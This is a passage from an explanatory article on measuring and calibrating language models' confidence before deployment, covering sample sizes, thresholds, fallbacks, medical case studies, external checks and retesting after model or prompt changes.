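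GPT-4o mini's AUROC varied widely within datasets, and many datasets had some columns above 0.9 and others below 0.5. Dataset explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Good results on one column were therefore weak evidence about other columns in the same dataset.

Some columns are harder to predict than others. When Ren and colleagues divided each of GPT-4o mini's scores by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data, the dataset explained 53% of the variation in the adjusted scores. The model had stronger and weaker subjects, but anyone deploying it needs to know how well it will perform on the actual task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may score higher, but some columns will still be harder for them to predict.

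The 19% figure measures discrimination, so it does not directly show how well calibration carries over. Calibration was generally poor, with a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama. On many tasks the probabilities were consistently too high or too low, which a deployer can correct with labelled cases for that task.

Without labels, the spread of a model's probabilities was the best early sign of success. GPT-4o mini's average AUROC was 0.72 over all tasks, but 0.84 on those where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. Asking the smaller models how well they would do was almost useless. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread to choose which tasks to test first, but still advise testing on labelled data before any important use.

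### What resemblance to training data gives

Deployers often give a model work that resembles material it has seen many times, such as standard contracts or textbook calculations. Researchers have measured some effects of this resemblance, while others are inferred from related results.

| Effect | Measured or inferred | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | Measured | Nine models averaged 85% on popular riddles and 51% on altered versions |
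| Often a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy | Measured, with exceptions | GPT-5.4's ECE before answering was 0.205 on translated trivia and 0.421 on local Marathi facts |
| Test scores that overstate performance on new work | Measured for accuracy, inferred for calibration | Models did worse on altered riddles if they had memorised the originals better |
| Remaining errors made with full confidence | Measured on general questions, inferred for familiar work | Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on 21% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence |
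| No warning when a case only looks standard | Mostly inferred | Models did not rate economics problems as harder when an irrelevant passage cut their accuracy by 12 points |

A few misleading cases can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose that 95 of 100 standard-looking cases really are standard, and the model is right on 96% of them. If each right answer gains one unit and each error loses nine, those 95 cases gain 57 units. If the model gives the usual answer to the other five and only one is right, they lose 35. The model is still right on about 92% of all the cases, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

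### Drawing and labelling the cases

A random sample of past work for each kind of question shows how well the model does on ordinary cases. The deployer should add three sets of questions that may be rare in past work: questions about events and changes after the training cutoff, altered versions of standard cases, and questions about local facts such as the organisation's own prices or a regional rule.

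To create the altered cases, the deployer can change one detail so that the right decision is reversed. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes two other useful changes for clinical multiple-choice questions, removing some of the information and leaving no correct option. A good system should then ask for more information or decline to answer.

These added sets need separate scores. If a deployer adds 100 difficult cases to 100 ordinary ones, the combined gap describes a workload that is half difficult cases. The deployer can estimate the gap in real work by weighting each set by how often such cases occur.

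The labels should come from real outcomes where possible. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a "silent mode" trial for AI systems that evaluate medical text, in which the system processes real cases but clinicians do not see its output. Such a trial would suit most workflows. It also provides outcomes for low-confidence answers. A deployer who records only the answers people acted on can't tell whether the threshold is too strict.

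Labelling errors also affect the threshold. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of their labels at random, the share of questions Qwen answered fell from 85% to 57%, because the extra apparent errors made the threshold stricter. Errors that follow a pattern could instead make the threshold too lenient, for example if the marker is another language model that accepts wrong answers because it has the same misconceptions as the model being tested.

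### How many cases to label

At 90% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±6 points with 100 labelled cases and about ±3 with 400. These case counts apply to each kind of question separately. A random sample of 400 cases from the mixed workload above would include only about 40 logic questions, and the interval for their accuracy would be about ±14 points.

Ruling out a bad use takes fewer test questions than approving a good one. If a model gets 70% of 100 logic questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 61% to 79%, well below the 90% that the costs require. If it gets 94% of 100 factual questions right, the interval is about 89% to 99%, so its true accuracy could still be below 90%. With the same score on 400 questions, the interval narrows to about 92% to 96%, which is entirely above 90%.

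To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, a deployer needs at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 0.05. Salem and colleagues encountered this limit when they set thresholds for Llama using only labels from a new set of questions. With 25 labels the model could answer none of the questions, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%.

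### Setting a threshold and choosing a fallback

For each kind of question, the deployer needs the lowest stated confidence at which answers are still right more than 90% of the time. The average accuracy above a threshold can hide a less accurate group near it. If 80 answers with 0.99 confidence are right 98% of the time and 20 with 0.91 confidence are right 70% of the time, the average is 92.4%. But if a right answer gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9, acting on those 20 loses an average of 2 units per answer. A correction fitted to that kind of question may help, but only if the model's confidence tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

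Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, simulated an assistant that made a recommendation about a medical image only when its confidence reached a fixed threshold. On the hardest of three question sets, MedGemma 4B made 76 wrong recommendations per 100 patients with its original confidence scores and 25 after calibration training. On the question set used for that training, the calibrated model made about 74 recommendations per 100 patients, of which 3 were wrong.

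With the same threshold, about 4% of the recommendations that passed were wrong on the familiar set, and probably about three quarters were wrong on the hardest set, where the trained model had an accuracy of 23% and an AUROC of 0.51. The sets differed in difficulty as well as familiarity, so either could have caused the failure. Either way, changing the threshold would barely help when confidence is that uninformative, so all such cases should go to the fallback.

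The value of the fallback also changes the threshold. The figure of 0.90 assumes that not acting gains nothing. If a person always finds the right answer, at a cost of half the gain from a success, the fallback is worth 0.50 per case. Acting on the model's answer is then better only if

$$10p - 9 > 0.5$$

which means that *p* must exceed 0.95. A cheap, reliable fallback therefore calls for a higher threshold.

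Retrieval suits facts that are local or may have changed. A mechanical check suits arithmetic, code and fixed formats, while a person may be the only option for cases that need judgment or information outside the record. None of these guarantees a right answer. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that search and step-by-step prompting reduced medical hallucinations, but a significant number remained. The deployer should test the model again with retrieval switched on, because the added text can change both its answers and its confidence.

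### Evidence from medicine

A study of cancer records shows how a good overall result can hide a few difficult kinds of case. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5 mini decided whether each change of treatment began a new "line of therapy", a stage of treatment that researchers use to choose comparable patients. Clinicians had already made the same decisions.

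| Change of treatment | Number | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a different class of drug | 488 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Change involving a transplant | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| Repeat of one type of two-drug combination | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| All changes | 780 | 56 | 7.2% |

The model was about 93% accurate overall, but its errors were concentrated in unusual cases. For example, a transplant could be part of the original plan or a response to a relapse, and this was often unclear from the record. The model's confidence scores did little to identify these errors, since it rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10.

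Oni and colleagues then estimated confidence from how often clinicians had overruled the model on similar changes. In a simulated review, clinicians checked the patients with the lowest confidence first until no more than 5% of all patients still had an error. They had to review 45% of patients when ranked by this estimate, 62% when ranked by the model's own confidence, and 82% when ordered randomly. If they had known exactly where the errors were, they would have had to review 30%.

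The estimate based on clinicians' decisions had an ECE of 0.058 for whole patients, compared with 0.278 for the model's own confidence. Much of the model's calibration error was underconfidence, because Oni and colleagues multiplied its confidence in all of a patient's treatment changes. Six decisions at 0.9 gave a combined confidence of only 0.53, so the combined confidence was low for long histories even when every decision was routine. A deployer who combines confidence over several steps also needs to check the calibration of the combined figure.

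This simulation used a small group and took clinicians' judgment as the standard. Patients' later outcomes are a stricter test. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares how well a language model and intensive-care specialists predict a dangerous loss of blood flow in the brain after a burst aneurysm. The model's probabilities had limited but acceptable calibration, with a slight tendency to be too high in the later phases.

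The model classed fewer of the patients who developed the complication as low risk than the specialists did. However, it also classed fewer of the patients who stayed well as low risk, and it was no better at telling the two groups apart. Its advantage came from a more cautious threshold, which may be reasonable for a serious, treatable complication but creates extra work. No one has yet tested the result at another hospital.

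*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a correlation of at most 0.124 between models' stated certainty and their accuracy, so the stated certainty gave almost no useful warning of errors. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and may be a poor guide to current models. According to *CURA* (2026), most studies of language models for medical risk prediction concentrate on discrimination (how well a model separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients), so there is little evidence on calibration.

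### Whether external checks make confidence unnecessary

Hu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that calibration should be a primary target of evaluation and training. They treat many failures as forms of miscalibration, including confident falsehoods, stereotyped writing and poor decisions about when to use a tool. They also respond to the objection that a model's confidence is irrelevant if a program or a person checks every answer. They reply that external filters need calibration too. For example, a detector of false statements has to estimate how likely a statement is to be false.

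This is a good reply for checks that make an estimate, but not for exact ones such as calculators and formal proof verifiers, which have no confidence to calibrate. If an exact check covers the whole task and is easy to run, the deployer doesn't need the model's confidence.

Most checks cover only part of the task, so the deployer has to measure what they miss. Take the logic questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, and suppose that a check passes every right answer and a share *x* of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers that pass is

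$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.30x}$$

This exceeds 0.90 only if *x* is below 0.26, which means the check must catch more than 74% of the errors. Software tests might catch that share of common mistakes but still miss errors caused by a misunderstood requirement. The deployer can measure *x* with the same labelled cases used to test the model.

Repeated attempts make a weak check less reliable. Suppose the check passes 5% of wrong answers, independently each time, and the system keeps trying until an answer passes. On a problem the model always gets wrong, the chance of a wrong answer passing within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves a related result for systems that alternate between generating and checking. Small errors in the checker's calibration accumulate over attempts, so a guarantee that is adequate for a short run can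 become too weak in a long one.

When a person checks a model's answers, the model's confidence helps decide which cases that person reviews. In the myeloma simulation, better confidence estimates reduced the share of patients needing review from 62% to 45%. Reviewing every case would make those estimates unnecessary, but would remove much of the saving from using a model.

Hu and colleagues also argue that better models will not solve the problem, citing evidence that models with up to 70 billion parameters accumulate errors during text generation at about the same rate as much smaller ones. This evidence concerns the probabilities of generated text, which can behave differently from confidence in an answer. Progress does help on questions that become easy, because there is less room for overconfidence as accuracy approaches 100%. However, the gap between confidence and accuracy may remain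 on the harder work that people then give to the models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose adding a calibration score to every benchmark result. For most existing benchmarks this would take little extra work, because the tester already marks each answer and only needs to collect the model's confidence in it. Published scores would help deployers choose which models to test. They could not replace a test on the deployer's own task, though, given how much performance varied within the datasets of Ren and colleagues.

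### When to repeat the test

The deployer needs to set the thresholds again after changing the model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models used to decide when an assistant should offer help. The highest threshold needed to keep false alarms to 2% was more than three times the lowest. A provider can also update a model without changing its name (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026), so the deployer needs to test on a schedule as well as after announced changes.

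Changing the prompt can matter as much. Salem and colleagues set a confidence threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then asked the model to reason in writing. Its error rate on the questions it answered rose from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought the rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Wording the original prompt more formally had almost no effect, so a deployer can't tell whether a prompt change is harmful without testing it.

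*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled cases and rerunning the model on it whenever the provider, model version or settings change. Running the set twice before the change shows how much the results vary by chance. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of shifted cases and measures change as the share of requests whose outcome changes, for example from answering to declining or to passing the case to a person. This measure misses an answer that changes from right to wrong, so the deployer also has to mark the answers again.

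If another language model grades the answers, its version should stay the same throughout the comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that switching to a new version of an AI judge changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version. An apparent fall in accuracy could therefore come from a change in the judge's version.

The questions a model receives can also change while the model stays the same. Setting a separate threshold for each known kind of question reduces the risk from a change in their mix, but it doesn't cover new kinds. If the insurance assistant starts receiving claims under a new type of policy, those claims should go to a person until the deployer has labelled enough of them to set a threshold.
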